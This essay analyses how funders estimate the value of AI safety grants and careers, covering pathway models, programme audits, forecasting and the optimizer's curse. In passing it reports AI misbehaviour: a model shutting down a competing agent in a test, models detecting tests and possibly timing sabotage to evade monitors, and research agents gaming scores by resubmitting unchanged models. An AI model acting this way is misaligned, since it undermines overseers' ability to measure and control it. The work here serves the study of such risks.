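Sempere's conclusion still holds. He used an estimate that preventing one basis point of existential risk is worth $100 million to $1 billion, which makes 5.2 basis points worth $520 million to $5.2 billion, far more than GovAI's budget. The calculation leaves out any good GovAI does if AGI arrives after 2030 or somewhere else, so in that respect it is too low. Because Sempere wrote down every step, readers can find and correct the errors, which they couldn't do if he had only given the grant a score, such as 71 out of 100.

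### A career in AI safety, in dollars

A university student deciding on a career built a more elaborate pathway model in April 2026. It compares becoming a safety researcher with earning money and giving it to GiveWell's charities. The student aimed for a lower bound, so most of the inputs were deliberately sceptical:

- AI has a 0.75% chance of causing a catastrophe.
- Each doubling of total research effort removes 5% of that risk.
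- The student would contribute about 1.7 quality-adjusted research years before AGI arrives, on top of some 15,000 from everyone else.
- Only 30% of this would be counterfactual, since somebody else might otherwise take the job.
- About 90 billion lives are at stake, most of them in future generations.

The calculator estimated that the student would have to give GiveWell an average of $5.1 million a year to do as much good as the career would. It valued the whole career at $13.6 million. Multiplying the inputs above by the student's adjusted cost of $5,400 per life gives only about $9 million, so the full spreadsheet may include something the summary leaves out.

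A much bigger error emerged in May. The student had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, but one of its members pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. The calculator also relied on a January 2026 Samotsvety forecast of when AGI would arrive, which does not exist. The student had been using an AI model to find sources and could not remember where the 0.75% had come from. The student now warns that other numbers are probably wrong too, and stands by the result only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

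Replacing 0.75% with 25% and keeping the other inputs fixed raises the $5.1 million to about $170 million a year. The correction strengthens the case for the career, and the member of Samotsvety who reported the error thought most of the other inputs were reasonable. But the estimated effect of doubling research came from an online comment, and the student called the 30% a judgement call. The calculation also assumes that safety research cannot make things worse.

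Other estimates of the same quantity vary even more. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* puts the work needed to save one life at a year on pessimistic assumptions and five minutes on median ones. At 2,000 working hours a year, those figures differ by a factor of about 24,000.

### What is a lower risk worth?

The models described so far value risk reduction by the lives it saves. Jones values it in money, using the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their chance of dying. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US government agencies use figures of about that size.

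At this rate, even a person with no concern for future generations would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying. That is more than a year of American GDP per person ($85,000), or about 6% of GDP a year if spread over 20 years. Jones points out that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a pandemic with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%.

The money is worth spending only if it lowers the risk, so Jones adds a formula for that:

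remaining risk = (1 − φ) × δ + φ × δ × (1 − ξ)^G

Here δ (delta) is the risk without any spending, φ (phi) is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and G is total spending measured in years of GDP. ξ (xi) is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the share of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. In his central case, Jones assumes a 1% risk, half of it removable, and a ξ of 50%. He has no data on ξ and lets it range from 0 to 99% in his simulations.

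In the central case, Jones finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If a year's GDP would eliminate only 20% of the removable risk, the best level is 7.2% of GDP. In 65% of his simulation runs, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP.

These results are hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. People who would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk would pay $50,000 to remove the half that can be removed. In the central case, they pay 15.8% of their income for ten years, or about $88,000 at the $56,000 a year that Jones uses to calibrate the model. That spending removes only two thirds of the removable half, a reduction worth about $33,000 to them.

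The likely cause is a mismatch of units. Jones's equations measure spending as a share of income over ten years but the value of a life in single years of consumption, which makes lives look ten times as valuable relative to the spending. With both in the same units, optimal spending is zero in the central case and in ten of the other eleven cases Jones tabulates, and fewer than a third of the simulated runs would justify any spending. The same mismatch affects the average of 8.1% of GDP in his simulations.

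In the central case with consistent units, large spending is still worthwhile if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. At 5%, the best level of spending is about 8% of GDP a year. The case for large spending therefore depends on whether one believes the AI researchers or the superforecasters, and on the value of ξ, which nobody has measured.

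### When future generations count

With consistent units, only the case in Jones's table that includes future people justifies any spending. That case counts only one future generation, the same size as the present one, whose members each have twice as much life to lose as a 40-year-old American. Including them raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP in Jones's version, and from zero to about 5% with consistent units.

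Most people who count future generations count many of them. The career calculator uses 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, which gives an expected 50 generations, or 165 billion people. The student halved this because humanity might recover from an AI catastrophe, then added the 8 billion people alive today to reach about 90 billion. Counting only people alive today would reduce the career's value to about an eleventh.

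Averting one existential catastrophe is worth less if others are likely to follow. If the other risks came to 20% per generation, humanity could expect five more generations instead of 50, and the lives at stake would fall from 90 billion to about 16 billion. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it, under a range of assumptions. The effect is smaller if the danger is temporary, because humanity could then expect a long future if it survives this century.

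Counting future people can change how a safety grant compares with bed nets, or how much a society should spend on safety, but it doesn't help a funder choose between a monitor and a training method, because their relative values stay the same. A commenter on Taylor's estimates made a similar point about careers, which is that much of the case for AI safety rests on the enormous value of the future, as does much of the case for preventing engineered pandemics.

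## Can the estimates be checked against what happened?

The estimates can be checked only in part. A funder can count a project's outputs, such as papers published or people hired, and see whether anyone outside the project used the work, but it can't observe whether the risk of catastrophe fell. Even for outputs, hardly anyone in AI safety has published a comparison showing how much would have happened anyway.

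### An audit of 17 talent programmes

Programmes that train people for careers in AI safety should be among the easiest projects to check, because their main output is people with jobs. Funders have put at least $70 million into them. In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to the field audited 17 of these programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp. The auditor used AI to search for the programmes' published claims about their results, then checked each figure against the live page.

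| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, such as rejected applicants | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, reported that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define the term or give the number of graduates. Only AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The auditor concluded that rigour seemed to fall as funding rose. A MATS staff member instead suggested that AI Safety Camp had more reason to pay for an assessment because it had struggled to raise money.

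The same person said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. The audit covered only public evidence, so it can't show that funders are giving without evaluating impact. But nobody else can learn from an unpublished analysis or find its mistakes. A commenter who has tried to estimate the cost-effectiveness of AI safety projects for Manifund, a funding platform, wished Coefficient Giving would at least publish its rough calculations for grants above $10 million. Coefficient Giving has said it is considering a project to set clearer standards for how applicants track outcomes.

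ML4Good, a training programme outside the 17, responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment. The assessment included a response rate and the full cost per outcome, but it had no comparison group. ML4Good aims to add one for its next cohort.

The MATS staff member also objected that the programme mainly tries to get talented people into the field sooner, whether or not they would have got there eventually. Others pointed out that programmes save employers the work of screening candidates and introduce people who later start organisations together. A placement rate doesn't measure these benefits. To measure how much sooner participants enter the field, an evaluator would have to compare how long they and similar non-participants took to find their first safety job.

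### What alumni can and can't report

Programmes that mention counterfactual impact at all ask participants what would have happened without the programme. In one MATS survey, 46% of alumni responded, and 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise. An answer of "possibly" is only weak evidence that the programme made a difference. Non-response adds more uncertainty. If 46% of a programme's alumni reply and 78% of those credit the programme, the share of all alumni who would credit it could be anywhere from 36% to 90%.

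In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor suspected that people this motivated would have entered alignment research anyway, in which case MATS may be measuring how well it selects people rather than how much it helps them. That is plausible, but someone willing to take part unpaid might still have failed to find a mentor without MATS.

A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, has similar problems. MATS analysed 106 of the 123 responses and warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. Its table lists about 95% of respondents as working at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. All 18 people from the latest cohort are listed as working at a frontier lab, and 17 of them at an AI safety organisation. Some employers may count as both, but a coding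 error seems likely, especially because the written summary gives a lower range for safety organisations, from 50% to over 80%.

Respondents also reported how MATS had helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skills (32 people), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). According to the written summary, however, connections and credentials dominate. That holds only if one adds the last three answers together, which could count the same person three times.

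Alumni can report facts more reliably than they can answer hypotheticals. They know whether they had another offer, when they first heard of the field, and who introduced them to a co-founder. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research, the organisation he leads, would not exist without MATS. His statement is more informative than a "probably" ticked on a questionnaire, because others who were there can confirm or dispute it. But even Hobbhahn can't know whether he would have met the right people somewhere else six months later.

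### Comparing people who just got in with people who just missed

As a remedy, the auditor proposed a regression discontinuity design, which uses an admissions cut-off as a kind of natural experiment. Suppose a programme scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 80. Eighteen months later, 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety, but the figure is 55% among applicants who scored 80 or 81 and 40% among those who scored 78 or 79. If these two groups were about equally promising, the programme raised a borderline applicant's chance of working in the field by roughly 15 percentage points.

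This works only if a difference of a couple of points is weak evidence of a person's ability. One senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers support that assumption. The average change between an early rating and a later one was close to zero, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two junior researchers who eventually did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

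Most of the data already exist, because programmes keep application scores and evaluators can find many people's current jobs on public profiles. The evaluator would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the scores. Commenters added that whoever classifies the jobs should not know who was admitted, and that the programme should publish its definition of success before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the programme could run the analysis privately and release it only if the results looked good.

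Sample size is a harder problem. Even a simple comparison of two groups needs about 170 people in each to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 55%. ARENA, one of the audited programmes, admits about 30 people at a time, and LASR Labs admits 12 to 16. Several programmes would have to pool their data, and the result would be an average across all of them. A small study that found no significant effect would not show that the programmes don't work.

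Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good raised a deeper objection. A cohort of 15 may be worth running mainly for its best three members, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined, but a near-miss study compares the 15th applicant with the 16th. The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Nobody has the data to settle this. A lottery would help because it could include strong applicants as well as borderline ones. If a programme with 100 places chose 100 people at random from its best 200 applicants, the later difference in outcomes between those admitted and those turned away would measure the programme's average effect on all 200.

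The MATS staff member thought the drawbacks of a lottery were too great. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and a weaker cohort would waste that time. The most important results also take 6 to 18 months to appear, which is a long wait for people who expect artificial general intelligence within a few years. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to past applicants, which doesn't require mentors to accept anyone.

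Both designs also fail to show whether a programme adds people to the field or only changes who gets hired. Suppose 100 people get in and 100 similar people don't, and without the programme 50 from each group would have found safety jobs. The programme's reputation then helps its members win ten jobs that would otherwise have gone to people in the rejected group. An evaluator would compare 60 hires with 40 and report an effect of 20 percentage points, even though the field has gained no one, though it may still benefit if the ten who won the jobs are better at them. With an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people graduating from research programmes in 2026, such displacement could be common. To detect it, evaluators would have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead, and none of the 17 programmes had published that information.

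### Forecasting who will use the work

Uptake is closer to what a funder wants than hiring is. In August 2026, FutureSearch, which makes an AI forecasting tool, tried to predict uptake for 18 AI safety projects that were seeking money. A project's work counted as taken up if, by the end of 2028, a named outside actor took a publicly documented action that required significant resources and relied on the project's new work. Passing citations and social media posts did not count. The tool made about 78 web searches per project and estimated the probability of uptake if a donor gave none, part, or all of the requested sum.

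The forecast of what happens if the donor gives nothing allows for other donors giving instead, so the difference between the forecasts is meant to be the donation's counterfactual effect. The last column below shows that difference divided by the amount requested.

| Project and outcome | Full request | Chance with no donation | Chance with full donation | Points gained per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
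| ControlAI: 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US back its campaign statements | $1,000,000 | 39% | 70% | 3.1 |
| Token taxes: an official document or proceeding cites its policy memo | $370,000 | 41% | 62% | 5.7 |
| AI Safety Camp: recognised safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 |
| Transluce: two leading labs or safety institutes document using its tools in official tests | $1,960,000 | 21% | 31% | 0.5 |
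| Timaeus: two unaffiliated safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.5 |
| Tarbell Center: two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 1.8 |

ControlAI had the largest gain of the 18, at 31 percentage points, but AI Safety Camp gained far more per dollar. The outcomes are too different for either ranking to measure merit. The gains also depend on the threshold each question set. Tarbell's outcome was already 78% likely, so no donation could have added more than 22 points. If the question had required ten citations instead of two, money might have appeared to matter more.

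FutureSearch acknowledges that uptake is not the same as impact. Suppose uptake of one project would reduce risk by 1 basis point and uptake of another by 5. A grant that raises the first project's chance of uptake by 31 percentage points would reduce expected risk by 0.31 basis points, while one that raises the second's by only 10 would reduce it by 0.5. Uptake can even do harm. AI companies widely adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and people in AI safety still disagree about whether it helped or harmed safety.

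FutureSearch can score these forecasts at the end of 2028, an advantage over forecasts of extinction. But each project will have received only one amount of money, so nobody will see what would have happened with another. Looking at all 18 projects together doesn't help much. The probabilities add up to 5.9 expected successes if the donor funds nothing and 8.5 if the donor funds every request, for $15.8 million. Even if the outcomes are independent, chance would typically move the total by nearly two successes in either direction, so a count of seven or eight would be unsurprising whether or not the money had helped.

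The employee who published the results disclosed that the forecaster is the company's own product. The forecaster also didn't contact the applicants. A track record would address these concerns better than any disclosure, but there isn't one yet for this kind of question.

### How energy experts did

Energy technology is one of the few fields where researchers have checked formal expert elicitations against what happened later. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) compared past forecasts for six technologies with actual costs in 2019. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six as nuclear power, solar modules, onshore and offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolyser (a device that makes hydrogen from water).

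CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* compares experts' forecasts of the costs of six technologies with forecasts from two kinds of model. One kind assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage every time total production doubles, and the other that they fall by a fixed percentage every year. The models' ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, over horizons of up to ten years. But both the experts and the models overestimated the costs of five of the six. The researchers warn against concluding that models generally beat experts, because they compared few technologies and the technologies' costs are correlated.

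Experts' estimates of future wind power costs proved far too high. In 2015, researchers asked specialists for a middle estimate and a low estimate, with only a 10% chance that costs would fall below the low one. From 2014 to 2019, the cost of onshore wind power fell by 28% to 36%, and that of offshore wind by 28% to 49%. Both fell well below even the typical expert's low estimate. When the researchers repeated the survey in 2020 with 140 experts, the middle estimates of costs in 2050 were 43% to 54% lower than in 2015.

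Extrapolating from past costs would not have made the onshore forecast accurate. Costs had fallen by 10% to 20% with each doubling of capacity, but between 2014 and 2019 they fell by 35% to 46%. The experts who did best in 2015 had been more optimistic and allowed for more uncertainty. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) says that reviews of this kind commonly find overconfidence, with actual values too often outside the forecast range.

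Experts may do better with questions about what a technology is like. In one method, they rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising, and an analyst uses data from older technologies to convert the ratings into a rate of cost reduction. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that the resulting ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs for three technologies. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the check came after the costs were known and wide ranges overlap more easily. For AI safety, an analyst might ask engineers how hard a monitor would be to install, then calculate its effect on risk separately.

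The comparison with energy forecasts probably makes AI safety estimates look better than they are. Energy experts had years of prices to learn from, and their errors became visible within a decade, whereas AI safety experts have no such record for the size of the risk. Even a perfect forecast of wind power's cost would not show how much of the decline was due to research, since auctions, cheap finance and mass production also lowered the cost.

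### Do reviewers pick the best grants?

Grant review in medicine provides a much larger test. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranks grant applications by percentile, with 0 as the best score. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analysed 102,740 funded grants with scores of 20 or better, the range in which most funding decisions now fall. Scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how often other researchers cited the resulting papers.

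In a random pairing of one grant from the more-cited half with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations. Two smaller studies, one of over 400 grants and one of 1,492, found no correlation between scores and productivity.

An earlier analysis of 137,215 grants, including some with worse scores, reached a more favourable conclusion. A score about ten percentile points worse went with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even between applicants with similar track records. The findings are compatible because the average difference is small compared with the variation between grants. In Fang and colleagues' data, ten points corresponded to about 96 citations on average, but the standard deviation between grants in the larger data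 set was 574. The scores are therefore of some use to an agency that funds thousands of grants, but close to useless to a funder choosing between two good applications.

All these studies cover only funded grants, so they can't show how the rejected applications would have done. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones. They suggest using review to find the top 20% and then awarding the money partly by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council already does something similar for one type of grant.

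A funder of AI safety research has less evidence to work with than the NIH. Its experts agree with each other little more than half the time on similar proposals, as the *TASTE* study found, and a widely cited safety paper may never affect how a company trains or monitors a model. But if the funder held a lottery among applications that reviewers can't rank, the losers would also serve as a fair comparison group. A few years later, the funder could check whether the winners had produced more than the losers and whether anyone had used the results.

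### When nothing bad happens

Finally, the absence of a catastrophe would not show that the research reduced the risk. Even if researchers develop safeguards and companies install them, there might have been no catastrophe without the safeguards either.

METR considered a version of this question in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

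If METR is right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is almost no evidence of whether safety research works. Suppose a funder thinks a set of safeguards is equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing. While models are weak, the annual chance of catastrophe might be 0.1% without working safeguards and 0.05% with them. A year without a catastrophe would then raise the funder's confidence in the safeguards from 50% to about 50.01%. With much more capable models, the chances might be 20% and 10%, and a safe year would raise the funder's confidence to 53%. Ten safe years in a row would raise it to 76%, but waiting for that evidence would mean accepting a 10% or 20% risk of catastrophe each year.

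Limited capability protects only temporarily. In January 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that companies mostly justified releasing models by showing that the models couldn't do dangerous things, and quoted a researcher who expected such arguments to fail within a year. In October 2026, METR still relied on limited capabilities when it judged the risk from misalignment, but the margin of safety had shrunk. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Anthropic raised its own rating of that risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, partly because its model Mythos 5 had shut down a competing AI agent in a controlled test.

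Neither the higher rating nor a year without a catastrophe shows whether safety research worked. The models became more capable over the same six months, and without the research the rating might have been worse.

Credit is also hard to divide when safeguards overlap. Suppose an AI agent tries to sabotage a project, and either a monitor or a limit on the agent's access would have stopped it. Removing only one of them would change nothing, so by the usual definition each has a counterfactual impact of zero, although together they prevented the sabotage. A funder who paid for both can claim the whole benefit. If two funders paid for one each, both could claim it, or both could say their safeguard made no difference.

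Smaller harms are easier to study because they happen more often and to some organisations but not others. For example, Anthropic had a model with strong hacking abilities in February 2026 but gave it only to selected partners until June, so that they could use it for defence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that many companies secured their systems as a result. An evaluator could in principle test this claim by comparing later break-ins at the partners with those at similar companies that had to wait. The comparison would be imperfect, since Anthropic did not choose its partners at random and they may have had better security to begin with.

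Researchers can also give the same model the same tasks with and without a monitor. This separates the monitor's effect from the model's limitations, at least in the test. But Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has found its models sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour, and suspects this happens more often than researchers can detect. A monitor that catches 90% of the sabotage in a test may catch much less if the model waits to sabotage tasks until it thinks the test is over.

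## Where do the estimates become unreliable?

The highest estimate in a ranking is usually too high, even when the method behind it has no bias. A funder can correct for this if it knows roughly how noisy its estimates are. Estimates that measure the wrong thing, or leave out the ways a project could do harm, are harder to correct. Some philosophers doubt that there is any correct probability to assign to a grant's long-run effects.

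### Why the best-looking project disappoints

Suppose a funder estimates the value of 20 projects. Their true values average 10 units, with a standard deviation of 3. Each estimate also contains a random error, with a standard deviation of 9, that is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. The highest of the 20 estimates averages about 27.7, but the project it belongs to is worth about 11.8 on average, because a project rarely comes first out of 20 without a large error in its favour.

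The option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, because the decision-maker picked it for its high estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and illustrated it with three options and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. If each option is one unit better than the next, the average shortfall is 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. The original paper gave the second shortfall as 0.22, but Smith and Winkler corrected it in 2007 after a reader noticed an error in their simulation.

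In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that the curse inflates the forecast of a project's value but does not necessarily lead to a bad decision. In the example with 20 projects, all the estimates are equally noisy, so the top one is still the best bet, and its 11.8 is better than the 10 the funder would get from a random pick. The funder would go wrong by comparing the inflated estimate of 27.7 with a well-measured 15 from another field and moving money out of that field.

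Value-of-information calculations have the same bias, because they take the estimated value of the best option under each possible study result and average those values. If a study has two equally likely results, and two grants are equally good under either result, the study is worthless. But if the estimated value of each grant under each result has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the calculation will value the study at 0.17 units on average. The calculation can never give a figure below zero, so the errors can't cancel out.

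### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

The standard correction is to pull each estimate towards the average, and to pull noisy estimates further:

adjusted value = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m)

Here m is the average true value, τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. In the example, the fraction is 9 / (9 + 81), or 0.1, so an estimate of 27.7 becomes 11.8. The top project is worth that much on average, so the funder should no longer expect to be disappointed. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, and Smith and Winkler describe such adjustments as "disciplined skepticism". The distribution of true values that the adjustment starts from is called the prior.

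Shrinkage can also change the ranking. Suppose another project has an estimate of 16, but the funder has studied it well enough to reduce the error to 3. The weight on its estimate is 0.5 and its adjusted value is 13, so it ranks above the project with the estimate of 27.7. The noisier project would need an estimate of 40 to match it.

Estimates in AI safety often differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, so it makes more sense to apply the formula to their logarithms. If one standard deviation is a factor of about 3 for the true values and a factor of 10 for the errors, a project that looks 100 times as good as a typical one is probably only about 2.5 times as good.

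*Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), by GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky, bases a broader argument on shrinkage. Karnofsky objected to donors who multiply a chain of guesses and act on the result as confidently as they would on a measurement. Such a donor would let a child drown to save a $1,000 suit if a wild guess suggested that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives.

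Karnofsky took an example from a beer-rating site that adds ten imaginary average reviews, each 3.66 out of 5, to every beer's real reviews. A beer with three perfect reviews gets about 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets about 4.70.

He also applied the formula to extravagant claims, using mathematics that Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, worked out for GiveWell. Suppose the value of a person's actions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and somebody claims that an action is worth X, with an error of about X. The adjusted value is X / (X² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10, and 0.01 for a claim of 100. On these assumptions, larger claims above 1 lead to lower adjusted values. This would be a serious problem for any AI safety grant whose case rests on a tiny probability of an enormous benefit.

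The result depends heavily on the prior. The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that a normal or lognormal distribution is wrong for such cases. If one action in a hundred comes from a group whose true values have a standard deviation of 100 instead of 1, the claim of 100 is worth about 0.46 instead of 0.01. Anyone who thinks a few safety projects are far better than the rest should shrink high estimates much less than Karnofsky's formula implies.

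The prior also needs a reference class. A funder could compare the monitor with other monitors, with all AI safety grants, or with research grants in general, but it has no measured average for any of them. Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the choice can matter by supposing that an estimate of $100 per life saved belonged to a charity in the top 5% of its field. The typical charity in that field would save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities span a factor of 10,000 in cost-effectiveness, but for about $260 if they span a factor of 10.

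In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019), a former GiveWell analyst is more pessimistic about correcting estimates by shrinking them toward a prior. Shrinkage works well for an organisation with records of both its past estimates and the measured results, but most philanthropists have neither. The analyst thinks that inventing a prior to fill the gap only makes a guess look scientific, and recommends checking whether a project looks good under several different models.

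A rough prior is usually better than none. A funder that takes estimates at face value is in effect assuming that true values vary without limit. Suppose the funder of the 20 projects wrongly believes that the standard deviation of their true values is 6 instead of 3. It would still adjust the top estimate to about 15.5, which removes three quarters of the exaggeration.

The funder can also learn how much to shrink without observing any project's true value. If two people estimate the same projects independently, the correlation between their estimates equals the weight to give each estimate. In the *TASTE* study, researchers who had not yet discussed the proposals agreed on the better one 53% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.09. A funder relying on one such researcher should therefore shrink the scores by about 90%. Even that may be too little, because errors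 that both people share look like real differences between the projects.

### When the score improves but the aim may not

Random errors average out as a funder collects more estimates, but the gap between a score and the safety it is meant to measure remains. If researchers choose methods by their scores, they will also favor methods that raise scores without making models safer.

Measurable problems attract effort because researchers can show progress on them, and AI has made that progress easier. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes,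 and submitted the model for scoring, then tried again for up to 48 hours.

The agents reduced all ten failures. Their methods also worked on an unseen benchmark, on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in most of the audits that used longer conversations. Experienced researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

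That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it is subject to the optimizer's curse, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had exploited the noise by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score.

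Chen and colleagues took several precautions against agents finding methods that improved only the score. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise, so in the main experiments the agents had to improve three to five at once. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero. An ordinary average would give it 53%.

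These results are good evidence that a method reduces deception in general, but weaker evidence about failures for which no test exists. Suppose measurable failures account for 100 basis points of risk and unmeasured ones for 400. A method that halves the measurable failures removes 50 basis points, but an analyst who treated the score as a measure of overall alignment would credit the method with removing 250. If a quarter of the improvement carried over, so that unmeasured failures fell by 12.5%, the method would remove 100 basis points in total. If training instead made those failures 12.5% worse, for example by teaching models to hide them, the benefit would disappear.

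Researchers could estimate the carry-over by leaving a whole failure out of the training and checking whether it improves anyway. It might not, since Chen and colleagues note that fixing one failure can make another worse. In a separate experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures together in an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the released model's 72%, but the audit covered the same ten failures.

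In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about research that nobody can score reliably. If AI agents find no way to align the next model, people will at least know that the agents failed. But if the agents' work looks convincing and contains systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, people will confidently deploy an unsafe model. This could happen even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research.

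Failures that go unmeasured today may be measurable later. Chen and colleagues suggest building tests automatically from a few examples of a new failure, and training models to predict failures from those seen in earlier generations. This would help with problems that first appear in a mild form, but not with a failure that nobody sees until it causes a disaster. Cheap progress on measurable failures is also a reason for funders to expect a lower marginal return from paying people to do the same work.

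### Can safety research make things worse?

Most of the pathway models described earlier multiply positive numbers, so they can't produce a negative estimate. But a successful safety project could increase the risk in at least two ways.

Safety research could speed up the development of dangerous AI. A method that makes models follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful, which attracts customers and investment. Suppose the risk is 500 basis points and each extra year of preparation would lower it by 25. A project that brought dangerous AI forward by three days would then add about 0.2 basis points of risk, enough to cancel the expected benefit of the $2 million monitor grant.

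A project could also lead a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if released. Safety research lowers this to 1.5%, and the company releases the system. If the company would have released it anyway, the research has cut the risk from 5% to 1.5%. If not, the research has raised the risk from zero to 1.5%. The research therefore reduces the expected risk only if the chance of release without it was more than 30%. If the research lowers the true risk only to 4%, but leads the company to believe it has fallen to 1.5%, that threshold rises to 80%.

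A company can reason correctly and still accept a risk that the public would reject, because it receives much of the profit from a release but bears only a small part of the harm from a global disaster.

There are good counterarguments to both mechanisms. A company that faces strong competition will probably release its system with or without the research, so the chance of release is well above 30%. A small project also speeds up AI development very little. If it accounts for one ten-thousandth of a year's progress, it brings dangerous AI forward by less than an hour, and the harm is about 1% of the monitor's benefit. If companies would have developed the same method anyway for commercial reasons, the grant causes neither the harm nor the benefit.

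These replies are weaker for research that companies can use immediately and would not have done themselves, which may include reinforcement learning from human feedback. Theoretical work has less commercial use today, but it could remove the last obstacle to releasing a much more dangerous system later.

Even a small chance of harm can change an estimate a lot, because the chance of success is also small. After allowing for adoption and for other teams, the monitor grant has a 2% chance of making a difference. If it does, it would remove ten basis points.

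| Chance that the grant adds ten basis points of risk | Expected reduction | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 basis points | $10 million |
| 1% | 0.1 basis points | $20 million |
| 2% | None | No net benefit |
| 3% | −0.1 basis points | The grant does harm |

The funder may be unable to tell 1% from 3%. The analyst has to estimate the harm separately, because halving the benefit to be cautious would still leave a positive number.

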